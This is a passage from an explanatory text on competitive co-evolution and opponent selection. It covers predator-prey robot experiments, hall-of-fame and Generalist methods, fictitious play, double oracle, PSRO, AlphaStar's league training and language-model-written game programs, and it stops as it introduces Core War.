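Each column shows the record of one prey champion. In the arms race, the prey of generation 6 escapes every predator up to its own generation, and only later predators catch it. The filled circles are therefore in the lower left of the square and the open ones in the upper right. The number of prey that a predator can catch rises from one to seven. In the cycle, every predator can catch four.

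Real tournaments look much less tidy, and they take a lot of computation. A full tournament for a run of 500 generations requires 250,000 contests, so Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, used only every tenth champion, which cut the number to 2,500. Their simulated creatures, made of jointed blocks, competed to be closer to a cube. In one run, the champion of about generation 110 could beat every sampled champion from the other population across all 500 generations. Its own population still soon replaced it with a creature that did even better against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a counter to that creature and took the lead.

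### Robots that cycled, and robots that did not

Nolfi and Floreano bred neural networks to control two small wheeled robots in a square arena 47 centimetres wide. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could move twice as fast, but it had only infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 centimetres, which did not cover its left and right rear. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, or about 50 seconds.

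Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. A robot's score came from ten contests, normally against the champions of the ten previous generations. Each setting had ten runs. Nolfi and Floreano report data from simulations, but they had repeated the basic experiment on real robots and saw no significant difference in performance or dynamics. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, describe various efficient ways to chase and escape that emerged within a few generations.

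In the basic setting, the average score in the master tournament did not rise. Scores in single runs rose for periods, but then dropped suddenly.

| | Prey stays still near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator approaches the prey | Predator usually wins | Prey usually escapes |
| Predator waits for a good moment to attack | Prey is safe | Predator often wins |

A predator that approaches can surprise a motionless prey from its unprotected side, but it is too slow to catch one that keeps moving. A predator that waits can intercept a moving prey as it passes but never reaches one that stays still. As in matching pennies, each cell of the table leads to the next. In the best run, the prey adopted fast movement in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. Predators began to wait in generation 10, stopped 28 generations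 later, and started again in generation 57.

Nolfi and Floreano then drew the ten opponents at random from all previous generations, as in a hall of fame. The same kinds of behaviour appeared, but they lasted longer, so evolution could refine them. Scores in the master tournament rose steadily and came close to the maximum.

A cross-test compared the two methods directly by playing the champions of one against those of the other. It keeps one set of robots fixed and compares its results against two sets of opponents, one from each method. The opponents that are harder to beat come from the better method. In this setting, the hall-of-fame robots were harder to beat, though by a smaller margin than in the tournaments.

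The result changed when the prey also had a camera, with a 240-degree view. Tournament scores now rose on both sides even without a hall of fame. Nolfi and Floreano had expected this, because a prey that can see the predator can refine its escape instead of switching to a completely different behaviour. Scores rose even more with a hall of fame, but three of the four comparisons in the cross-test favoured the robots evolved without one. In the fourth, hall-of-fame predators found hall-of-fame prey harder to catch than prey evolved without one.

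Later accounts often mention only this second result, although the first cross-test favored the opposite conclusion. Both results also varied a lot from run to run. The comparison was between a short and a long memory of past champions, because the robots evolved without a hall of fame still had to face the champions of the ten previous generations.

Nolfi and Floreano blame the accumulation of old champions, which reduces the pressure from current opponents. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, call this the ossification of selection and add that it tailors the strategies to the history of one run. A short archive avoids much of this, but anything older than its oldest member can be lost.

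### Why better results against ancestors can mislead

Miconi used the camera experiment to argue that historical progress is not the same as overall superiority. With a hall of fame, the robots became better at beating old champions but still tended to lose to opponents from outside their own run. Even steady improvement against opponents from the same run therefore does not guarantee improvement against opponents in general.

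A CIAO plot or a master tournament therefore cannot establish global progress. Miconi compares using them for this purpose to testing a statistical model on the data that trained it, a well-known error. About half of a champion's opponents in a master tournament are the ones its ancestors evolved against, and the rest descend from those. Suppose that all the prey in a run escape by turning left. Predators could learn to cut them off ever more efficiently and produce a perfect arms-race grid, but the grid would not show whether they can catch a prey that turns right.

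The argument holds as long as such a case is possible, even if the camera result is not typical. The tournaments are still useful. As Miconi notes, if the first champion of a run beats no opponents and the last beats them all, the last is probably better in general too. Small differences in tournament results are much less reliable evidence of general improvement.

Opponents from other runs offer a fairer test, since neither side has adapted to the other. When Miconi and Channon tried this on their cube-grabbing creatures, the ranking changed. One population included several champions that had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run, while a population from the second run had none. But when both also faced creatures from the other run, the first population's champions did much worse than the second's from about generation 100 onwards.

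Miconi also tested whether a short archive helps in evolving fighting creatures. He ran each method 14 times and compared the methods' champions after equal numbers of contests, up to 200,000. Scoring creatures against one current champion and three from the previous 15 generations gave worse results at first than scoring them against three current champions, but better results in the long run. Its long-run advantage over using four current champions was not statistically significant. An archive can therefore improve results against outsiders, but part of the gain may come from having one more opponent.

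Nolfi and Floreano drew a different lesson, that cycling may not be a failure. They took the best co-evolved robots from several settings, kept each one fixed, and evolved new opponents against it from random starting points. In all the settings described so far, the new opponents reached perfect or nearly perfect results, so even the most general champions had a simple counter-strategy. They argue that if no single strategy can deal with every opponent, the best a population can do is switch to the right counter-strategy each time, as it does when it cycles.

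This may be true of their robots, whose networks had only two output units and no hidden layer. But a robot that recognises its opponent's behaviour and adjusts to it during the chase could combine several counter-strategies in one. Nolfi and Floreano suggest this themselves, and expect cycling to favour such robots. A programmer who needs a single good controller also cannot use a population that is suited only to its current opponents.

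Co-evolution showed a clear benefit in a more complex setting, an arena with 13 obstacles where the robots located each other by lamps and light sensors. When predators evolved against a fixed champion prey, the best of them caught it less than 15 per cent of the time in eight runs out of ten. Almost none of the first predators could catch it, so selection had hardly any differences to act on. Co-evolved predators started with easier prey, and in nine runs out of ten the best ones caught the best prey at least 25 per cent of the time.

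### Testing strategies on opponents they did not train against

Miconi's comparison with statistics suggests a remedy. Machine-learning researchers guard against overfitting by testing a model on data held back from its training. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, applied this idea to predators and prey. Their Generalist method has 80 robots on each side and lets one side evolve at a time:

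1. Choose ten strong opponents that differ in which robots do well against them.
2. Choose the ten robots that do best against each of these opponents.
3. Let the ten robots evolve for 100 generations against the ten opponents. Each makes one mutated copy per generation, which replaces it if it does at least as well.
4. Test the evolved robots against all 80 opponents, including the 70 they did not train against.
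5. Rank them together with the original 80 robots and keep the best 80.
6. Repeat from step 1, and let the other side evolve after every 500 generations.

Suppose that a robot scores 0.40 against every opponent. During training, its descendant improves to 0.70 against the ten chosen opponents but falls to 0.35 against the other 70. Ordinary selection would count this as a large gain. Averaged over all 80 opponents, however, the descendant scores (10 × 0.70 + 70 × 0.35) / 80 = 0.39, so it ranks below the original robot. It survives only if at least ten of the 90 candidates are worse. (The actual ranking gives more weight to results against strong opponents.)

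All 80 opponents belong to the current population, so in Miconi's terms this is still a test of local progress. The method works only if the 70 held-back opponents are varied enough to represent opponents not yet encountered.

Simione and Nolfi ran the method five times for 150,000 generations, far longer than the runs of the 1990s. The final predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against the prey of generation 10,000. Their relative fitness had not risen, because the prey had also improved. Predators kept improving against the prey of the final generation until about generation 80,000, and prey kept improving against the final predators until about generation 120,000. These opponents came from the same run, so Miconi's objection applies.

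A control version trained all 80 robots against all 80 opponents, which left no opponents for a separate test. It showed no lasting progress of either kind, and in a cross-test, which avoids the objection, its robots did worse than those of the full method. The control had eight times as many training opponents, so having more opponents was not enough to produce lasting progress. But it also trained all the robots at once instead of ten at a time, and Simione and Nolfi did not separate the effect of this change from the effect of omitting the test.

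They also tested the choice of opponents with a simplified version that kept the filter but trained robots against the ten opponents with the highest average scores, without ensuring they differed. It used unweighted averages for the final ranking. This version also progressed for about 100,000 generations, but its final robots were somewhat weaker.

The robots' behaviour also became more complex, as measured by how much a robot changes its speed and direction from one moment to the next. With the full method, this measure rose until about generation 90,000 and was strongly correlated with performance, but some of the improvements made the robots' behaviour simpler.

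### Four methods with equal computing time

In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (January 2025), Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca compared a newer version of the Generalist method with three methods that use archives. The simulated robots were 17 centimetres wide and moved in a walled arena of 3 by 3 metres. The predator and prey both had infrared sensors, sensors that detected the floor's shade, and a camera with an all-round view. The prey was slightly faster, with a top wheel speed of 10 radians per second against the predator's 8.5. Each robot was controlled by a neural network with 25 internal memory units, so it could take account of earlier events in a chase more easily than the robots of 1998 could.

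A chase lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. If the predator caught the prey at step C, the scores were

predator: (1,000 − C) / 1,000

prey: C / 1,000.

A capture at step 300 earned the predator 0.7 and the prey 0.3. If the prey was still free at the end, it scored 1 and the predator 0.

All four methods changed the networks in the same way. In each generation, the program made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent and scored each in ten chases against ten different opponents. It then moved the parent's settings in the direction of the better copies, with some momentum from earlier generations. The methods differed in the number of parents and the choice of opponents.

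| Method | Parents per side | Opponents in training | Stored champions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | Ten at random from the archive | One from every generation |
| Maxsolve\* | 1 | Ten at random from the archive | Up to 25,000 |
| Archive\* | 10 | Ten at random from a shared archive | Ten from every generation |
| Generalist | 80 | Ten that do best against the chosen parents | None |

Archive is the hall of fame with random sampling. Maxsolve\* modifies de Jong's MaxSolve. Once its archive is full, it removes a champion if another stored champion did at least as well against opponents from every period of the run. Archive\* evolves ten separate populations on each side and puts all their champions into one archive, which should make the opponents more varied.

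The new version of Generalist was simpler than the 2019 version. Every 20 generations, it copied ten of the 80 parents, chosen at random. The copies trained against ten opponents and then faced all 80. The best copies replaced the worst parents if they performed better. A copy that had become too specialised could still replace a very weak parent, but its original stayed in the population unless it was also among the weakest.

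Each method had ten runs of 75 billion simulated steps. Nolfi and Pagliuca took the best predator and the best prey from the last 40 generations of every run, which gave 40 of each, and played every predator against every prey.

| Method | Average score of predators | Average score of prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive\* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

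The methods rank in the same order for predators and prey. A predator that caught every prey at step 428 would score 0.572, and one that caught every prey at step 718 would score 0.282. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.4. Two of the ten Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, and two of the Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators.

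Generalist also led in cross-tests between pairs of methods. Generalist predators scored 0.12 to 0.14 more against prey from the other methods than against Generalist prey. Generalist prey scored 0.23 to 0.27 more against the other methods' predators than against Generalist predators. All these differences were statistically significant. Archive\* was also significantly better than Archive. The paper concludes that Archive\* outperformed Maxsolve\* too, but neither cross-test between the two met the study's threshold for significance.

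Nolfi and Pagliuca also held a master tournament with champions from the start of each run and from ten later points. Robots evolved with all four methods improved over the whole run, but only those evolved with Generalist improved from every point to the next. The last Generalist robots did better the further back their opponents came from, right back to the first generation. With Archive and Maxsolve\*, this was true only for opponents from the last four of the ten phases, and with Archive\*, only for the last three for predators and the last five for prey. Opponents from earlier phases were not consistently easier to beat, which suggests that the robots had lost some of their ability to deal with them.

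The Generalist champions still had specific weaknesses. One otherwise effective predator spun on the spot when a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it. Such failures were rare, but they show that robots can remain vulnerable to unusual opponents even after 75 billion steps.

### What the comparison leaves open

The Generalist method's lead is large and appears on both sides, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The p-values still warrant some caution, because ten runs provide only ten independent champions per side, however many chases each plays. It is harder to tell which part of the method produced the lead.

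The number of parents is one possible explanation for the differences in score. Archive and Maxsolve\* had one per side, Archive\* had ten and Generalist had 80, and their scores rise in the same order. Having more parents makes the opponents more likely to differ from each other, with or without a filter. Archive\* supports this explanation because it differs from Archive only in using ten populations, which raised the average score by 0.13 for predators and 0.10 for prey.

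Archive\* also makes the comparison fairer than the numbers of parents suggest, because it trains ten robots per side in each generation, as Generalist does. Over 20 generations, this takes up to 160,000 chases for the two sides together, and the tests against all 80 opponents add less than a tenth to that. The two methods therefore do almost the same amount of training for the same number of steps. Generalist was still ahead by 0.16 for predators and 0.11 for prey. Its filter could explain this gap, but so could its larger population or its choice of strong opponents. Separating these explanations would require running Generalist without its filter, or Archive\* with 80 populations. The 2019 control came closest to running Generalist without its filter, but it used a different evolutionary algorithm and other robots' settings.

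Generalist keeps no archive, but old strategies can still survive as opponents, because a robot can stay among the 80 parents for many generations, as long as it does well enough against the opposing population. The momentum in the updates also carries some information about earlier opponents, as Nolfi and Pagliuca point out, but this is true of all four methods.

The comparison may understate how well the rival methods can perform. Nolfi helped to invent Generalist, and he and Pagliuca designed Archive\* and the modification of MaxSolve. They changed MaxSolve because they thought its rule for removing opponents was unsuitable for intransitive games, so the result for Maxsolve\* is weak evidence of how the original would perform. They did try several archive sizes and chose the one that worked best. The comparison included no method that uses only recent opponents, so it does not show whether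 a hall of fame can do worse than such a method, as it seemed to in 1998. It also left out random opponents, although mixing them with evolving ones had often helped in Othello.

All the results come from one task, in which a small difference in speed determines how hard each side's problem is. Nolfi and Pagliuca chose the speeds so that neither side would reach the highest or lowest possible score, which makes disengagement less likely than in many other contests. They call for tests in other competitive settings and have published their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

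## StarCraft II: training against a weighted league of opponents

A hall of fame gives every old champion the same chance of appearing as an opponent, however weak or repetitive it is. Game theorists offer an alternative, which is to decide how much each stored opponent should count. If wⱼ is the weight of opponent yⱼ and the weights add up to one, strategy x scores

f(x) = w₁g(x, y₁) + w₂g(x, y₂) + … + wₙg(x, yₙ).

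Equal weights on the current population give ordinary relative fitness. The best-known program to use unequal weights on a large scale is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar's players are neural networks that learn from their own games instead of reproducing with mutations, but as in co-evolution, each player's score depends on opponents that are also improving.

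### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In every round, each side finds its best response, the strategy that earns the most against the opponent's average strategy so far. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that playing against this average is like facing an opponent who picks one of its past strategies at random before each game and sticks to it. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies converge to an equilibrium, although the best responses keep changing.

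Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper, and it is still paper after each player has thrown rock once and paper once. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well, so the next throw depends on how the players choose between equally good throws. The table shows how often each player has used each throw after 31 rounds.

| If two throws are equally good | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response earns per game |
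|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the other throw | 10 | 11 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Keep the current throw | 10 | 15 | 6 | 0.16 |

If players switch, they soon settle into streaks of three. Players who keep the current throw have streaks of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, with each new streak longer than the last. In both cases, each throw's average share approaches one third, but it does so much more slowly when players keep the current throw.

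Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe the same sensitivity to ties in a class of games. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges in polynomial time, and Zhang and Sandholm count this conjecture among the oldest open problems in game theory.

### The double oracle method

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the double oracle method in 2003. It weights stored strategies by their usefulness instead of by how often they have appeared:

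1. Start with one or a few strategies for each side.
2. Calculate the payoffs between all stored strategies, and find an equilibrium of this small game.
3. For each side, search the full game for the best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture.
4. Add the best responses to the stored strategies and return to step 2. Stop when neither side can improve on the equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both sides starting from rock, it takes three rounds.

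| Round | Stored by each side | Equilibrium of the stored game | Best response | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing better | 0 |

Rock has no weight in round 2 because paper beats it, but the program still keeps it. In round 3, rock becomes useful again because it beats scissors. A search that kept only its latest champion would now return to rock and restart the cycle.

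Equilibrium weights also solve the problem of repetitive champions. Suppose a hall of fame holds 198 players who always throw rock, one who throws paper and one who throws scissors. With equal weights, always throwing paper scores an average of almost 1. At equilibrium, the 198 rock players share a third of the weight, and always throwing paper scores an average of 0.

Rock-paper-scissors also shows the method's weakness. As Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, the program had to list every strategy, because the only equilibrium uses all three. The method saves work only if a small set of strategies is enough. It must stop eventually, since every round before the last adds a strategy. But a game with many moves can have an enormous number of strategies, and Zhang and Sandholm proved that the number of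 rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game if the program makes unlucky choices among best responses.

### Nash memory

In the same year, co-evolution researchers reached a similar idea while working on a different problem, the loss of abilities that a population will need again. Ficici and Pollack (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution*, proposed an archive called Nash memory, which represents its contents as an equilibrium mixture. It doesn't require best responses and can use whatever strategies the evolutionary search finds. The mixture approaches the quality of an equilibrium strategy without getting worse along the way. It is also the result of the run, so nobody has to choose a champion.

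Ficici and Pollack tested it on the intransitive numbers game, in which the coordinate with the smaller difference decides the winner. The strategies (5, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 3) form a cycle in this game, so each gets a third of the weight. If the search then finds (6, 6), which beats all three, (6, 6) gets all the weight. Suppose the search next finds (1, 7), which beats (6, 6). If the archive still holds the old strategies, the new equilibrium gives a third of the weight each to (6, 6), (1, 7) and (3, 3). Although (3, 3) has the lowest total of the five strategies, it beats (1, 7). If the archive had deleted (3, 3) when its weight fell to zero, the search would have to find it again, so the protection depends on having enough storage.

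The original guarantee covers only symmetric games, in which both players choose from the same strategies. Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis (2006), in *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games*, extended the method to games in which the players have different roles, such as predator and prey.

### PSRO: learning the best response

For a game like poker or StarCraft, no program can search all strategies for an exact best response. Lanctot and colleagues' method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), therefore replaces that search with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network gradually adjusts its play to increase its reward. In each round, a new network trains against stored opponents, which the program draws according to their weights. The program then plays the trained network against the stored ones, adds the results to the payoff table and recalculates the weights.

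PSRO can weight opponents by any rule, so it includes several older methods as special cases. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give the double oracle method. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent makes strategies cycle endlessly in games like rock, paper, scissors.

Lanctot and colleagues warned against relying on equilibrium weights alone. A network that trains only against an equilibrium mixture never encounters the situations that those opponents avoid, so it may handle them badly. As a compromise, they gave every stored opponent a minimum share of the games. With 20 stored opponents and γ = 0.1, each gets at least 0.1/20, or 0.5 per cent. This resembles the mixture of evolving and random opponents in Othello.

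### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only part of the map. Each player controls one of three races with different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that has an estimated 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Its networks first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. They then improved by reinforcement learning in a league of the learning players and frozen copies of their earlier versions.

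Playing all frozen copies equally often would waste many games on opponents that a player already beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritised fictitious self-play. If player A beats opponent B with probability x, A faces B with a probability proportional to f(x), where f is one of two formulas:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

f_var(x) = x(1 − x).

The first formula gives larger shares to opponents that are harder to beat, and a larger p strengthens this effect. The second gives the largest shares to opponents about as strong as the agent being trained. The table shows the shares for four stored opponents, with p = 2 in the first formula.

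| A's chance of winning | Equal weights | f_hard | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

For the opponent in the last row, f_hard is 0.8², or 0.64. The four values add up to 0.90, so this opponent's share of the total is 0.64/0.90, or 71 per cent.

This matters most when a weakness is rare. Suppose a player wins 95 per cent of its games against 99 opponents and only 10 per cent against one other opponent. With equal weights, the difficult opponent appears in one game out of 100 and hardly affects the average. With f_hard and p = 2, it appears in about 77 per cent of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe f_hard as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result, whereas training with equal weights maximises the average. Unlike equilibrium weights, the formula does not correct for duplicates, so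 ten copies of a difficult opponent get ten times the weight of one.

The league had 12 learning players of three types.

| Type | Number | Opponents | When it starts again from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 3 | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players, by f_hard; 15% former main agents it can no longer beat and frozen main exploiters | Never |
| Main exploiters | 3 | Current main agents, or earlier ones chosen by f_var if the current ones are too strong | Every time it adds a copy to the league |
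| League exploiters | 6 | All frozen players, by f_hard | With 25% probability when it adds a copy |

Main agents added a frozen copy of themselves to the league at regular intervals. Exploiters added one when they could beat all their targets in more than 70 per cent of games, or when they reached a time limit. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

### Exploiters and the return of relative fitness

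A main exploiter is trained only to beat the current main agents. This is the narrowest form of relative fitness, which led to overspecialisation in other experiments. Overspecialisation does no harm here, because nobody intends to use the exploiter as a player. If it finds a trick that works against a main agent, the trick reveals a weakness, even if almost any other opponent could stop it. A frozen copy of the exploiter then stays in the league so that the main agent can practise against it.

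Hillis's parasites likewise exposed weaknesses in sorting networks, but they could lose a test as they evolved, even if it would be needed later. AlphaStar avoided this by keeping its exploiters in the league. Restarting an exploiter from the imitation network also pushes it towards a different weakness instead of refining its attack on the previous one.

An exploiter that has just restarted may lose every game against the current main agents, which gives it nothing to learn from. The formula f_var guards against this disengagement by favoring earlier, weaker versions that the exploiter sometimes beats.

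Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while most of the intransitivity came from the exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues looked across the whole league for rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70 per cent of the time. They found about 3,000,000 that included at least one exploiter, and about 200 among main agents alone. Some of this gap reflects the number of exploiters. But even if only a tenth of the players had been main agents, about one group of three in 1,000 would have consisted of main agents alone, whereas only about one cycle in 15,000 did.

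### What the league added

To measure the effect of each part, Vinyals and colleagues ran shorter experiments with one race and one map. They tested the resulting main agents against a fixed set of opponents and calculated Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means a more one-sided contest. In these runs, which had no exploiters, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against its own past versions to measure forgetting.

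| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Training only against the current version produced a strong agent that was prone to forgetting. Weighting all opponents equally prevented much of the forgetting but produced the weakest agent, which fits Nolfi and Floreano's worry about the hall of fame. Combining the two methods kept the advantages of both.

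Adding exploiters to this combination raised the rating further. The last column compares whole leagues, each playing an equilibrium mixture of its members.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning roughly 70 per cent of games against the agent trained without exploiters. The test may somewhat overstate the full league's advantage, because 20 of the 57 test opponents were league exploiters from an earlier run of the same method. The Othello comparisons had a similar problem.

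Human data made an even larger difference. In another set of short runs, agents that learned without it reached a rating of 149, compared with 1540 for those that used it fully. The league therefore built on human play rather than discovering good StarCraft play from nothing. Recorded games provided a varied set of competent strategies, and training penalized agents for moving too far from human play.

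In anonymous online games against people, the final main agents reached the Grandmaster league with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players, compared with 84 per cent for the imitation networks alone. During training, the main agents also improved against 17 strategies that had never been in the league. Both tests avoid Miconi's objection to judging progress by opponents from the same run. But the human opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and could not study it over many games, so the matches do not show how well it would resist someone looking for a weakness.

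Later work suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) gave exploiters specific goals and reports that they were much better at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the whole league.

### Why middling play needs many opponents

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offer an explanation of why a large league helps. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height represents strength and whose width represents the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies are extremely bad or good, and wide in the middle because players of middling strength can have many different styles.

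Suppose a game has rock, paper, scissors and a fourth strategy, T, that beats all three. A program stores two strategies and replaces the older one with anything that beats the pair on average. If it holds rock and paper, another paper qualifies because it beats rock and ties with paper. The program can then go on to scissors and back to rock without finding T. If the program instead stores rock, paper and scissors, each of these wins once, loses once and ties once against the stored strategies. Only T has a positive average, so the next change has to be an improvement.

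In larger games, Czarnecki and colleagues use equilibria to define the levels. The strategies in an equilibrium of the full game form the top level. They remove these, find an equilibrium of the remaining strategies to get the next level, and so on. They prove that if a population contains a whole level, any strategy that beats every member must belong to a higher level. A population therefore needs the most members where the levels are largest, and fewer as play improves beyond that point. Starting from human games helps because the search then begins above many of the large middle levels.

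They also proved that the middle can be enormous. Players in a long game can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, and then win or lose on purpose according to a table of who should beat whom. Any pattern of results is therefore possible, including a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in Go. No sensible player would use such strategies, so the proof doesn't show that a normal search would run into these cycles.

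The evidence for the shape itself comes from samples of strategies in nine games. For most of the games, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 players by varying the depth and random choices of standard search programs. Small populations trained on these samples cycled, while populations above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the experiments. This is consistent with the robot comparison, in which methods with more parents did better.

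The samples may not represent all strategies, and nobody can calculate the critical size for a large game in advance. Some games also have a different shape. In Blotto, where players divide their forces between several battlefields, the levels keep getting wider as play improves, so even the best players need many strategies. No population size stopped the cycling in an artificial game made up entirely of cycles.

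### The cost of searching for best responses

Fictitious play and the double oracle method converge if every best response is exact or nearly so. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee such responses. If an exploiter fails to beat the main agents, they may have no weakness, or the exploiter may have failed to find one. An equilibrium among stored strategies is also not guaranteed to hold against a strategy that no search has produced.

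Each new response also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to solve a whole learning problem to find it. Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this is worthwhile on five large games that were still small enough to compute exactly how much a perfect opponent could win. In over 7,000 training runs, PSRO and a method based on fictitious play did not outperform much simpler methods that improve a single network by having it play against itself.

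Self-play alone can cycle, as it did when AlphaStar's agents forgot what they had learned. The simpler methods limit the size of each change and reward networks for keeping their choices varied. That reward probably works much like mutation, which stopped the outward spiral in matching pennies. The result is a good reason to try the simpler methods first. It doesn't show that AlphaStar's league was unnecessary, because the five games, which included versions of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, were far smaller than StarCraft.

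Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, asked how much weight a newly added strategy should get. An earlier method, online double oracle, adjusts the weights gradually by the multiplicative rule discussed for matching pennies, but makes them all equal again whenever it adds a strategy, which discards the information in the old weights. Wang and colleagues instead give the new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been included from the start. This weight is quick to calculate because a strategy's total payoff over all past rounds equals the number of rounds times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy.

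For example, suppose two stored strategies have weights of 2 and 1, and the newcomer's imagined history gives it a weight of 3. Their shares become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first two keep their 2-to-1 ratio. Equal weights would give each strategy 1/3. In experiments on small games, including poker, the method could put too much weight on a few strategies, and a version that partly discounted the past did better. The proven bound covers only opponents from the discovered population.

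Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used an evolutionary search to choose the weighting rule. In their system, AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites the program that sets PSRO's weights, and selection keeps versions whose strategies lose less to a perfect opponent. The system found a complicated rule that was competitive with human designs across 18 games. Only four of those games were used for selection, and Li and colleagues report that a much simpler version of the rule generalised better. The search had apparently overspecialised the method itself, adding details that suited those four games.

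### Language models that write the best response

Language models can also supply the strategies, but they often play poorly when they choose each move directly. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, found that choosing moves this way can lead to strategies that are easy to exploit. Bachrach, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Code Generating Large Language Models and Self-Play to Iteratively Refine Strategies*, instead had a model write complete checkers programs and used PSRO to choose the programs' opponents.

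Each run started with three programs written by a language model. In every round, each pair of stored programs played 1,000 games, and fictitious play on the table of results gave approximate equilibrium weights. The model then read the code of the whole mixture and wrote several programs to beat it, and the one with the best win rate was added to the population. After five rounds, the three original programs made up three eighths of the population but together had about a quarter of the equilibrium weight, averaged over 20 runs.

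Bachrach and colleagues conclude that the new programs were stronger, but the test measures only relative fitness. Each new program was the best of several attempts to beat the stored programs, so it could receive a higher weight by exploiting their particular mistakes without playing checkers better in general. A match against outside programs would have been more informative.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added such a test and let the model revise its programs after seeing their results. One game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws, where a good player looks for patterns in the opponent's choices. After 20 rounds of PSRO, the researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 programs, most of them from international competitions. The scores are wins minus losses per match.

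| How the program got new strategies | Average score | Largest average loss to any opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees no opponents | 135 | 614 |
| Model sees opponents' code and revises its own | 160 | 38 |
| AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

When the model had no information about its opponents, it wrote programs that scored well on average but lost very badly in their worst matchup. When it could see the opponents, that worst loss was much smaller. AlphaEvolve had the smallest worst loss but a much lower average, as one would expect if training concentrates on the strongest opponents. Reinforcement learning was a weak comparison here, since a player who throws at random would average about zero. The test programs were also not entirely new to the model, because its training data probably included strategies for such a well-known game.

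The equilibrium often put almost all its weight on the latest program, so a model shown only opponents with substantial weight might get just one and write a program narrowly tailored to it. Showing the model the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better.

In a small version of poker, the AlphaEvolve mixture lost an average of 4.4 per match of 100 hands to a near-equilibrium player. Against an opponent that always called, it won 110, while the near-equilibrium player won 62. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method can work for StarCraft, where descriptions of the situation and the opponents' strategies would be difficult to fit into the text a model can read at once.

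## Core War: programs written by a language model to beat their ancestors

In the checkers and rock-paper-scissors experiments, language models wrote programs to beat a weighted mixture of opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses no weights. In each round, a language model writes and revises programs for the game Core War, and the search keeps the one that does best against the champions of earlier rounds, which stay unchanged. Separate tests against hundreds of human-written programs measure whether beating one's ancestors also helps against unfamiliar opponents.

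### Programs that fight in a computer's memory

Core War is a game from 1984 in which players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple language called Redcode. A simulated computer loads the programs at random places in a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and runs them in turn, one instruction at a time. The memory does not separate instructions from data, so a program can overwrite its opponent's code or its own.

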